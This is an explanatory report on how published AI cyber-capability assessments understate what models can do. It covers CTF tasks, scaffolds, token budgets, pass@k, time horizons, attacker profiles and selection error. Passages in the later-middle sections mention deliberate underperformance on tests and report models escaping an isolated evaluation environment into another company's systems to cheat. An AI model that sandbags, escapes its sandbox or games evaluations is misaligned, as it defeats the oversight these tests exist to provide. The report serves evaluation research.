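# Estimating how far published AI cyber assessments understate what models can do

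## What a cyber assessment measures and why its score is a lower bound

Companies that build large language models, and some government institutes, test how well those models can hack. They usually publish the results as the share of security tasks that a model solved, and the companies rely on these results when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. Each score depends partly on which tools the testers gave the model and how long they let it run. Someone with more money or better software may get more out of the same model, in which case the published score understates what that person can do with it, and it is hard to estimate by how much.

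### One assessment from start to finish

Many assessments use capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). A CTF is a self-contained security puzzle that the solver completes by finding a secret string of characters, called the flag. The format comes from human hacking competitions. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level, into a test for language models called InterCode-CTF. Each task consists of an instruction, some files and a flag. In task 79, which *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reproduces, the solver gets a public key and an encryption script and has to break RSA, a standard encryption method, three times.

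A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers put it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. In task 79, the scaffold first shows the model the instruction and the file names. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write its next command. When the model has a candidate string for the flag, it submits the string through a second tool. An automatic check, called a verifier, then marks the answer right or wrong. For a CTF, the verifier only has to compare two strings. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) lets an agent continue or give up after a wrong answer.

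Testers have to limit how long the loop runs. Some cap the number of turns (rounds of command and output), while others set a token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. They also run each task more than once, because the same agent will often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 ten turns per attempt on 85 of the InterCode tasks. It solved 40 with one attempt at each task and 53 with up to ten.

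Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is easy to confuse with the average success rate per attempt, and published results contain both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a success rate of 39% on the hard tasks of one test suite. For another suite, it reports that the model solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once.

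CTFs test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. Testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many linked steps. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results of both kinds for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. On the harder CTFs, the model had about five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and it succeeded 73% of the time at expert level. The range, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, 20 hours of human work. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model.

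AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that progress on the range was still rising with the number of tokens when the budget ran out, and the institute expects that a larger budget would have brought more. It concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given network access, which is a lower bound on its ability and sets no upper bound.

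### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is everything that people do after a model's main training to bring out its best performance on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes most of the usual methods. In rough order of rising cost they are:

1. Prompts that get the model to plan, or to break the task into parts. These cost little beyond somebody's time.
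2. Tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter, internet access or ready-installed security programs.
3. Longer attempts and more of them, sometimes with a step that picks the best of several answers. The bill grows with the number of tokens.
4. A better scaffold, with fuller memory or separate planning steps. This takes skilled people days or weeks.
5. Several copies of the model that criticise one another's work, which adds engineering and multiplies the tokens.
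6. Further training on the kind of task in question. This needs data and computing power, and also either the model's parameters or a developer who offers training as a service.

The order is not strict, because a long run can be cheap. On AISI's CTFs, an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The combined effect can be large, and AISI cites research that equates the gain from such methods with using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

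The elicitation gap is the best score that a stated actor can reach within a stated budget, minus the reported score, for the same model on the same tasks:

gap (actor, budget) = best score (actor, budget) − reported score

In an illustration from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If a tester reports the 5%, the elicitation gap is at least 25 percentage points for an actor who can pay for 50 million tokens, and larger if that actor also has a better scaffold. There is no gap for an actor who can afford only 2 million tokens and has nothing better than the tester's scaffold. The gap therefore depends on the kind of attacker and their budget, which fits the purpose of these tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes that purpose as finding out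 what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish.

A published score can also overstate what users can do with a model. For a December 2026 report, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards switched off. A member of the public who uses the same models with the safeguards on may well do worse than the published result.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testers as standing in for a user who builds a scaffold for a dangerous task. The gap between the testers' score and what such a user could achieve shows how well they filled that role. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed judging whether elicitation has gone far enough by asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's score. If it could, the published score mostly reflects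 the testers' set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats any claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a test configuration.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

AISI's December test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra results show that those two models can break in with AISI's scaffold and budget. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is much less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability or may only have needed different software or more tokens.

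Agents often fail tasks for reasons outside the model. Turtayev and colleagues found that agents on InterCode-CTF often discovered the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The scaffold they started from showed the model only its last five steps and cut every output to 500 characters. With a better scaffold, their agent solved 81 of 85 tasks. They then undid single improvements to measure what each contributed. Returning to the old way of reading the model's commands reduced the total to 73, even though the model's knowledge of security was the same.

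Testers miss successes in the same way when the token budget is too small. About 8% of the tasks that AISI ran with large budgets were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the model couldn't solve them.

Some test tasks are broken. Turtayev and colleagues dropped twelve InterCode tasks that relied on internet resources no longer available, and one more whose flag was outdated. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* excluded ten tasks as erroneous. A working test can also stop a model before it reaches the skill being tested. Mythos Preview failed AISI's Cooling Tower range, which tests attacks on the computers that run industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial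 systems.

A model that can do a task may also fail every attempt by chance. If attempts are independent, ten failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as about 26% per attempt.

METR's laborious remedy is to have someone read the record of each failed run and check that the task, scoring, infrastructure and scaffold did not cause the failure. This review catches cases where the model found the flag too late. It cannot catch a better approach that nobody on the team thought of, and it may not catch a model that underperforms on purpose. On deliberate underperformance, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that a capable model can behave exactly like an incapable one, so behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on ability unless the model cooperates. Pushing such a model harder does not help, although a more discerning evaluator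 might. Deliberate concealment is therefore a separate problem from weak elicitation, and a larger token budget does not solve it.

Successes also need checking, because solutions to public CTFs circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven took only a turn or two, which suggests the tasks were easy, but the team could not rule out memorization. Agents can also cheat. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS recounts that they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A verifier that compares strings cannot distinguish a stolen flag from one obtained by solving the task, though finding an unknown vulnerability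 on the way to the answers is itself some evidence of hacking ability.

The score is a lower bound only on success at the tasks in the test. AISI's April ranges had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, adds that CTFs give the model an explicit target, which a real attacker may have to work out. A model could therefore score well and still fail against a well-defended company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists errors in both directions, with leaked test data inflating scores and poor elicitation lowering them. Even for the tested tasks, the score is a lower bound only once testers have ruled out leaks and cheating.

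### Why the size of the gap matters

Developers compare these scores with thresholds set in advance. Most of the frameworks the Frontier Model Forum surveyed focus on two: whether a model would significantly help people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and whether an AI system could carry out an attack from start to finish without a human. Companies often test before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to release. OpenAI's top cyber level, Critical, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, among other things. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased.

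That kind of statement is easy to make from a high score but harder to make from a low one, because a company that wants to place its model below a threshold needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and the test gives a lower bound. The shift from 5% to 30% in AISI's illustration could move a model across a threshold with no change to the model itself. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures have to allow for more ability than testers have demonstrated, and that nobody can be certain how much more. In METR's protocol, the developer adjusts a score for possible later elicitation by others before comparing it with a threshold. This adjustment requires an estimate of the elicitation gap.

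Others do carry it out. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A developer can watch for such improvements and tighten its controls when a model runs on its own servers, but not when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download its parameters, modify them and train them further. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore asks developers to test elicitation before they release an open-weight model, and to publish every score as a lower bound together with the conditions that produced it. It also calls the gap between a model's score and what it can do the best argument for restricting access at all, because a developer that cannot bound what others will get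 out of a model has a rational motive to limit who may use it.

People disagree about how large the gap usually is. One side holds that published assessments systematically understate what models can do, because testers use small budgets and sometimes, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, do not give the model crucial tools. AISI and Irregular found that recent models make productive use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets typical in the field, which supports this view.

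Others argue that a competent, fairly simple scaffold already elicits most of a model's capability, so easy improvements soon run out. Turtayev and colleagues found that an elaborate search over many possible next steps did no better than their simpler agent, and AISI says that extra budget rarely changed a result until late 2025.

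## Choosing the attacker, the budget and the unit of comparison

The elicitation gap depends on the attacker and the budget, so anyone estimating it has to choose both first. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could elicit over a given timespan, rather than what a model is capable of. Government testers have similar guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to elicit as much ability as their question requires, which is not always the maximum.

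### Standing in for a human adversary

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which use much the same techniques. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or further training a model. The developer needs a substitute for the attacker, usually a team of testers. The elicitation gap concerns only this human adversary. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do when inputs in real use trigger behaviour that it did not show in tests. The usual worry is that the model deliberately performs badly when tested, and the developer has to construct a pessimistic substitute for the model.

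Whether the testers are a good substitute for the attackers depends on how their labour and skills compare. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so if they fail to get the model to do something, the terrorists will probably fail too.

No team can stand in for the entire research community in this way. Redwood answers that lone attackers depend on what the community publishes, which the testers can also read. This argument holds only if the testers repeat the exercise when methods improve, and only for weak attackers, since a state can have good unpublished methods.

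### Three attackers

AISI says malicious actors differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject (which they need to write good prompts and judge the output) and their computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses a RAND scheme that sorts attackers by people, time and money. The two lower rows of this table use the scheme's rough figures.

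| Actor | Skill | Money | Access to weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public tool | Can install a coding agent, knows little about security | Tens of dollars | Uses a hosted model, or an open-weight one that somebody else has modified | Hours |
| Skilled team | Ten experienced security professionals | Up to $1 million | Can modify open-weight models and train them further | Months |
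| Well-funded state | About 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of published work | Up to $1 billion | As for the team, and perhaps stolen copies of closed models | Years |

RAND's budgets cover a whole operation, so only part of the money would go to elicitation. OpenAI's assumed adversary has a seven-figure budget and is at or somewhat above the level of the skilled team.

The novice's row would have looked harmless in 2025. In an earlier RAND study, people given eight hours and chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder CTFs, even those with technical backgrounds. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same challenges. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a human helped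 a little when a process hung. Both the models and the scaffold had changed since the first study, so the comparison does not measure an elicitation gap, but it does show how little skill an attacker now needs to get a good result.

The actors also differ in which improvements they can get. Money buys more and longer attempts. Building a good scaffold takes skill, but as Goemans and colleagues point out, it spreads freely once the method is known, and then the novice has it too. A state can add resources nobody else has, such as undisclosed software flaws or a government-only cyber range. A developer can hardly estimate how much these help, so any figure for the state's gap is mostly guesswork.

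An attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but the most capable models are closed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

The budget matters even for an attacker with modest funds. On AISI's 32-step range, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Ten runs with either Opus model cost about $850. One of RAND's lesser attackers, a single capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, could pay for about 117 Opus runs.

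Suppose a model completes the attack in 3% of runs. A tester with ten independent runs would see no successes about 74% of the time. The professional with 117 runs would get at least one success about 97% of the time. This assumes that failure has no consequences, as on a range without defenders. On a real network, a few failed attempts might expose the attacker.

### Percentage points and odds

Once the attacker and budget are fixed, the assessor still has to decide how to express the gap. Publishing both scores is safest, since readers can then convert them as they like. But people also want to compare gaps across models and tests, and all the usual units can be misleading.

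Percentage points are the simplest unit of comparison. If a better scaffold takes a model from 30% to 46%, the gap is 16 points. But a model at 90% can gain at most 10 points, however good the scaffold. This shrinking of visible differences as scores approach 100% is called the ceiling effect.

Odds deal with part of the problem. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio compares them before and after:

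odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = new odds / old odds

new p = new odds / (1 + new odds)

A success rate of 30% has odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Doubling the odds gives 0.86, a success rate of 46%. A success rate of 90% has odds of 9, and doubling them to 18 raises the rate to only 95%. The second gain is less than a third of the first in percentage points, but it almost halves the model's failure rate.

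Odds ratios are infinite when a score rises from zero or reaches 100%, and close to 100% one more solved task can change them greatly. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks in one of Irregular's suites. Solving one more would have raised the odds from 10 to 21, an odds ratio of 2.1.

An odds ratio from one suite also can't safely be applied to another, because an average score doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. Doubling its odds on those seven leaves them at zero, so its score stays at 30%. The calculation from 30% to 46% applies to a single task, or to a suite of tasks that are about equally hard for the model.

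### Time horizons and months of progress

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. To calculate it, testers need tasks of many lengths, a human time for each, and the model's success rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success, with 2.5 million tokens per task. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found horizons of roughly three hours at 50% success for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These figures are not directly comparable with AISI's because the success rates and token budgets differ.

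Within one study, though, horizons can express an elicitation gap. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus results, re-running the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, now with ten million tokens, raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. If horizons have been growing at a steady rate, this converts into months of progress:

months = doubling time × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

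The horizon grew by a factor of 3.39, which is 1.76 doublings. Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the gap is about ten months. An attacker who could pay for the larger budget already had roughly the capability that the standard test would show in the best models ten months later. Some of the gain may have come from retrying rather than from the larger budget, since only the failed tasks got another attempt.

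The length of the gap in months depends heavily on the doubling time. Lyptus's longer trend, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 9.8 months, so the same gap equals 17 months on that trend. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. When progress is faster, a given gap equals fewer months, even though it helps the attacker just as much. Anyone who states a gap in months should also state the doubling time.

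The horizons are also uncertain because the human task times behind them are. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) based many of its task lengths on times from hacking competitions. Peters later agreed that these times are less comparable with other human times and may help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software work. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels out of the ratio and doesn't change the estimate in months, but errors that affect only the long tasks do not cancel.

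A bigger problem is that there are too few hard tasks to measure strong models. AISI has only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon, so better elicitation can make this unit useless for the newest models. Using the cap and a simple scaffold keeps the models comparable but understates what they can do.

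Testers can also measure a gap in months without a doubling time, by finding an older model with the same score. AISI did this for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on narrow tasks, and Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, on the ranges. AISI trusts the range figure less because it has few ranges.

Both lags are shorter than the ten months that GPT-5.3 Codex gained from extra tokens. An attacker with an open-weight model and a large budget might therefore match the published score of a better closed model tested on a small one. Open-weight models may not gain as much from extra tokens, since AISI finds that the most recent models benefit disproportionately. But Goemans and colleagues note that, outside security, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

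### Where "five to twenty times" comes from

AISI's protocol names no source for its figure of five to twenty times the training compute (the computing power that goes into training a model), but the numbers match Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed published techniques for improving a finished model and translated the gains into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

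compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match its improved score. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore more than 26, although each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

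Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. AISI presents these lower bounds as the two ends of a range. The survey's individual estimates run from no gain on some benchmarks to more than a 3,900-fold gain at following instructions, and Goemans and colleagues cite it for a thousandfold gain from specialised data.

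The survey, which ran no experiments of its own, warns that a huge gain may mean only that extra training barely helps on the benchmark used. For one pair of techniques on a maths benchmark, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the survey calls some of these extrapolated figures implausibly high. It also says that techniques aimed at the same task probably give diminishing returns, so multiplying their gains together could overstate the combined effect.

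The scaffold causes the worst problem for cyber assessments. A model without one cannot run commands, so no amount of extra training would let it match an agent on a task that requires them, and the ratio becomes meaningless. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two scaffolds instead, but in 2023 they found little data for such comparisons.

The old figure of five to twenty times the compute can also be converted into months, but the result can't be compared with the ten months from Lyptus's horizons because it covers only algorithmic progress, at a historical pace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, across language models from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, five to twenty times the compute equals 19 to 35 months of algorithmic progress.

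Later work suggests that the models people now test already include much of the 2023 gain. METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, only two of which were hacking challenges. With the same basic scaffold, OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, an increase comparable to that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a trained model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. These additions brought the rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could train the model only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights.

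The survey also predates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Goemans and colleagues note that extra computing at run time did little for earlier models and that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) changed this. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to project the compute-equivalent gain forward, but they say their write-up contains a lot of guess-work. The 2023 multiplier's baseline models lacked techniques that most products now include, so applying it to a current cyber score would count part of the gain twice and leave out most of what longer runs now add.

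## Varying elicitation effort within one study

Testers cannot get the elicitation gap for a current model from the 2023 multiplier, so they have to measure it. The most direct way is a sweep, in which they keep the model and tasks the same, raise the elicitation effort in steps and record how the score changes. The published score is one point on this curve, and the gap is the difference between that score and the score at the chosen attacker's budget.

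### Setting up the sweep

One model name can cover several versions, so keeping the model the same takes some care. AISI later tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed, in three of ten. Testers who changed versions mid-sweep would have attributed that improvement to their own elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a hosting company may serve a degraded model, for example because of a software bug, and advises testers to check that their first results roughly match the developer's.

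The next step is to choose a baseline. AISI's elicitation protocol, a checklist for its researchers, asks for an appropriate one. For the elicitation gap, that is the published assessment's own set-up, with the same scaffold, budget and number of attempts. A weaker baseline makes the gap look larger than it is. The protocol also covers finding and fixing egregious failures, which might include an agent being unable to call its tools. The gain from fixing such a failure counts towards the gap only if the failure was present in the published assessment, not just in the testers' copy of it.

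Testers also have to prevent data leakage, where information about the final test reaches the people or programs that tune the agent. The Network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% held out for the final score only. It describes tuning on the tasks used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A pilot on a few tasks then catches bugs before the expensive runs.

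After the pilot, the testers change one kind of effort at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with two unnamed models on InterCode-CTF and on Cybench, a harder set of about 40 CTFs from four competitions. It varied tokens, attempts, prompts, tools and the randomness of the model's output. Most of these changes made little difference. Prompts had no significant effect overall, although one model scored slightly lower on InterCode with two prompts that were more elaborate, at 62% and 63% instead of 67.5%. In its protocol, AISI asks researchers to report such negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

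Changing one kind of effort at a time is hard because the kinds interact. When Seah and colleagues removed the tool for running Python, the agents mostly worked around it through the command line, but on InterCode one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. With a tight token budget, the missing tool might have looked essential. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes a similar interaction on Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks. One scaffold did better than another under a fixed time limit, but most of the difference disappeared when the slower scaffold got more time. A tester who compared the two only at the original limit would have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in capability.

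The testers then plot the score against the cost. They can rescore finished runs for each budget instead of starting new ones. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran agents on Cybench, in most cases with a cap of $2.10 per attempt. They then rescored the same attempts with a cap of $0.80, counting any attempt that spent more as a failure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 55.6% under the lower cap and 74.4% with the full budget, a gain of 18.8 points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1). GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points, since it solved most tasks cheaply and already scored 91.5%.

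This recounting is fair because the agents did not know their budgets. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might have worked differently. However, the method only shows what happens below the cap the testers used.

The unit of cost can change which model looks stronger. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test on real-world software, Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at low dollar budgets because its tokens were expensive, but could achieve the best results with enough money. The study also varied time and money separately and found diminishing returns on both. Dollars are usually the most useful unit for measuring the elicitation gap because they can be compared directly with an attacker's budget.

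### Five ways to improve one agent

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, swept several kinds of effort in one study. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold for CTFs. After removing broken tasks from InterCode-CTF, they divided the other 90 into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. Their imagined attacker had no human expertise and no stronger model to draw on, so every improvement had to come from the model itself and from the verifier. They tried five methods:

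1. **More attempts.** The agent started each task afresh up to ten times. The success rate rose, by less with each further attempt.
2. **More rounds.** The agent could exchange more commands and outputs with the test machine within one attempt. This helped too, but the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.
3. **Rewriting the prompt.** After each failure, the model read the record of the failed attempt and wrote advice for the next one. This beat plain repeated attempts.
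4. **Self-training.** The researchers collected the 33 successful attempts from one run through the development tasks and trained the model further on them. It then did better on the test tasks, however many attempts it had.
5. **Rewriting the workflow.** The same model proposed changes to the scaffold and saw how each version scored on the development tasks. It found better versions, though the scores varied a lot along the way.

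Self-training for twice as long raised the model's single-attempt score on the development tasks but made its solutions less varied. Extra attempts therefore helped less, and with many attempts the model did worse than the one trained for less time. An attacker who gets only one attempt might prefer a different amount of training from one who can retry.

Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if it keeps a memory of earlier actions, like a login page that locks an account after several failures. They assume the attacker gets only one attempt in this case. An attacker analysing a copy of a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, so the environment is non-stateful and all five methods are available.

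They then gave every method the same budget of 8 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Those 8 hours cost less than $36 and were enough for 33 attempts of 20 rounds each but only five of 50 rounds, or for up to 15 cycles of rewriting the prompt. Self-training used 7.1 hours, including the final evaluation.

The baseline, the original agent with one attempt of up to 20 rounds, solved 58% of the test tasks on average. The best result was more than 40% higher in relative terms, or above 81%. Rewriting the prompt gave the largest gain. In stateful environments, where the attacker had only one attempt, the gains were smaller, and allowing more than 40 rounds did not improve results further.

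### How pass@k works

To measure the effect of more attempts, Wei and colleagues ran each task 12 times and calculated pass@k from the results. For one task with k₀ runs, of which c succeeded, the formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(k₀ − c, k) / C(k₀, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random from the k₀ all fail, so 1 minus the fraction is the probability that at least one succeeds. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

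If an agent solves a task in 3 of 12 runs, its pass@1 is 25%. There are C(12, 5) = 792 ways to choose five of those runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. The score is higher only because the same agent gets more attempts.

The formula does not work for rewritten prompts, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. For these prompts, the researchers checked whether any of the first k attempts had succeeded.

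They also give a curve that often describes how pass@k grows, taken from earlier research on repeated attempts:

pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^−b)

Here a is negative and b must be positive. The paper prints b as negative, but the curve would then fall as attempts increased. With one attempt the curve equals exp(a), so a baseline of 58% means a is about −0.54. If b were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the curve would reach 84% at ten attempts and 95% at a hundred.

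With these signs, the curve always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, so using it means assuming that the agent would eventually solve every task. A tester can therefore use it to estimate the effect of modest increases in attempts, but not to find the agent's upper limit.

### How much of the 40% gain is elicitation

The 40% figure compares a baseline of one attempt with a best result that allowed many. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, objects to this kind of comparison in general, arguing that a best-of-many score and a single-attempt score on a fixed budget don't belong on the same axis. Part of Wei and colleagues' gain comes from retrying, and the 40% figure does not show how much. A developer that publishes pass@10 would already have included much of the gain from retrying in its score. OpenAI, for example, reported o3 and o4-mini results for up to 12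 attempts.

An attacker who can retry would still benefit from this gain. But comparing prompt rewriting with plain repeated attempts is more informative, because both allow several tries. Rewriting did better, so even a high pass@k from plain attempts can understate what a simple improvement would achieve.

The small number of test tasks also makes the size of the gain uncertain, though some improvement is very likely. If the gain of 23 percentage points came from about eight of the 36 tasks going from never solved to always solved, a rough 95% interval for it would run from 9 to 36 points. The paper's error bars are narrower than this kind of interval because the researchers resampled the attempts at each task but kept the same 36 tasks. The bars therefore show how much the result might vary with repeated attempts, but not with different tasks.

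They also picked the best setting for each method from its results on the test tasks. Their budget limited the choice, but picking settings this way tends to overstate the scores.

### Why the best of many scaffolds looks too good

This overstatement is called selection error, and it can be large. Suppose a team tries 20 scaffolds on 40 tasks, running each task once, and that every scaffold has a true success rate of 50%. The scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of:

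√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The best scaffold will therefore appear to solve roughly 65% of the tasks. A team that reported this as an improvement over a 50% baseline would claim a 15-point elicitation gap when there was none.

The error grows with the number of scaffolds the team tried. The best of five would appear to score about 59%, and the best of a hundred about 70%. A reader who sees only the best scaffold's score cannot tell how much of it is luck, which is another reason to record negative results.

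In practice the errors are not independent, because the scaffolds share a model and some tasks are so easy or so hard that every scaffold gets the same result. This usually makes the selection error smaller. Repeated runs also reduce it. With five runs per task, the best of the 20 scaffolds would appear to score about 57% if each scaffold had a 50% chance of solving each task on each run. But repeated runs do not correct the error that arises when a scaffold happens to suit those 40 tasks and no others.

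Held-out tasks deal with both problems. The team picks its winner on the tuning tasks, then runs it once on tasks that played no part in the choice. In the example, the winner would average about 50% on those tasks. But if the team sees a disappointing result and goes back to tuning, the tasks are no longer held out.

Splitting the tasks, however, leaves fewer for the final score. With 90 tasks, the Network's suggested 20–30% leaves 18 to 27, which gives a standard error of about 10 to 12 percentage points for a true success rate of 50%. Wei and colleagues held out 40% of their tasks and still had a wide margin of error. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters.

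An attacker can sometimes run all 20 scaffolds against the same target and needs only one to succeed. The combined success rate reflects a real ability and may well exceed the 65% in the example. But it belongs on the curve at 20 attempts, not as the score of one excellent scaffold.

### What larger token budgets add

Raising the token budget involves less selection error because testers only let the same scaffold run longer. AISI and Irregular did this in March 2026, when AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Agents solved 8% of AISI's tasks only after more than 10 million tokens, and each doubling of AISI's budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

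This partly supports both sides of the argument about published scores, because gains continued beyond the usual budgets but each further gain of the same size required twice as much extra budget as the one before. AISI also warns that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and cannot fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

The pattern holds on cyber ranges too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million raised performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. This required no particular technical skill from the operator, so a novice with enough money could get the same gain.

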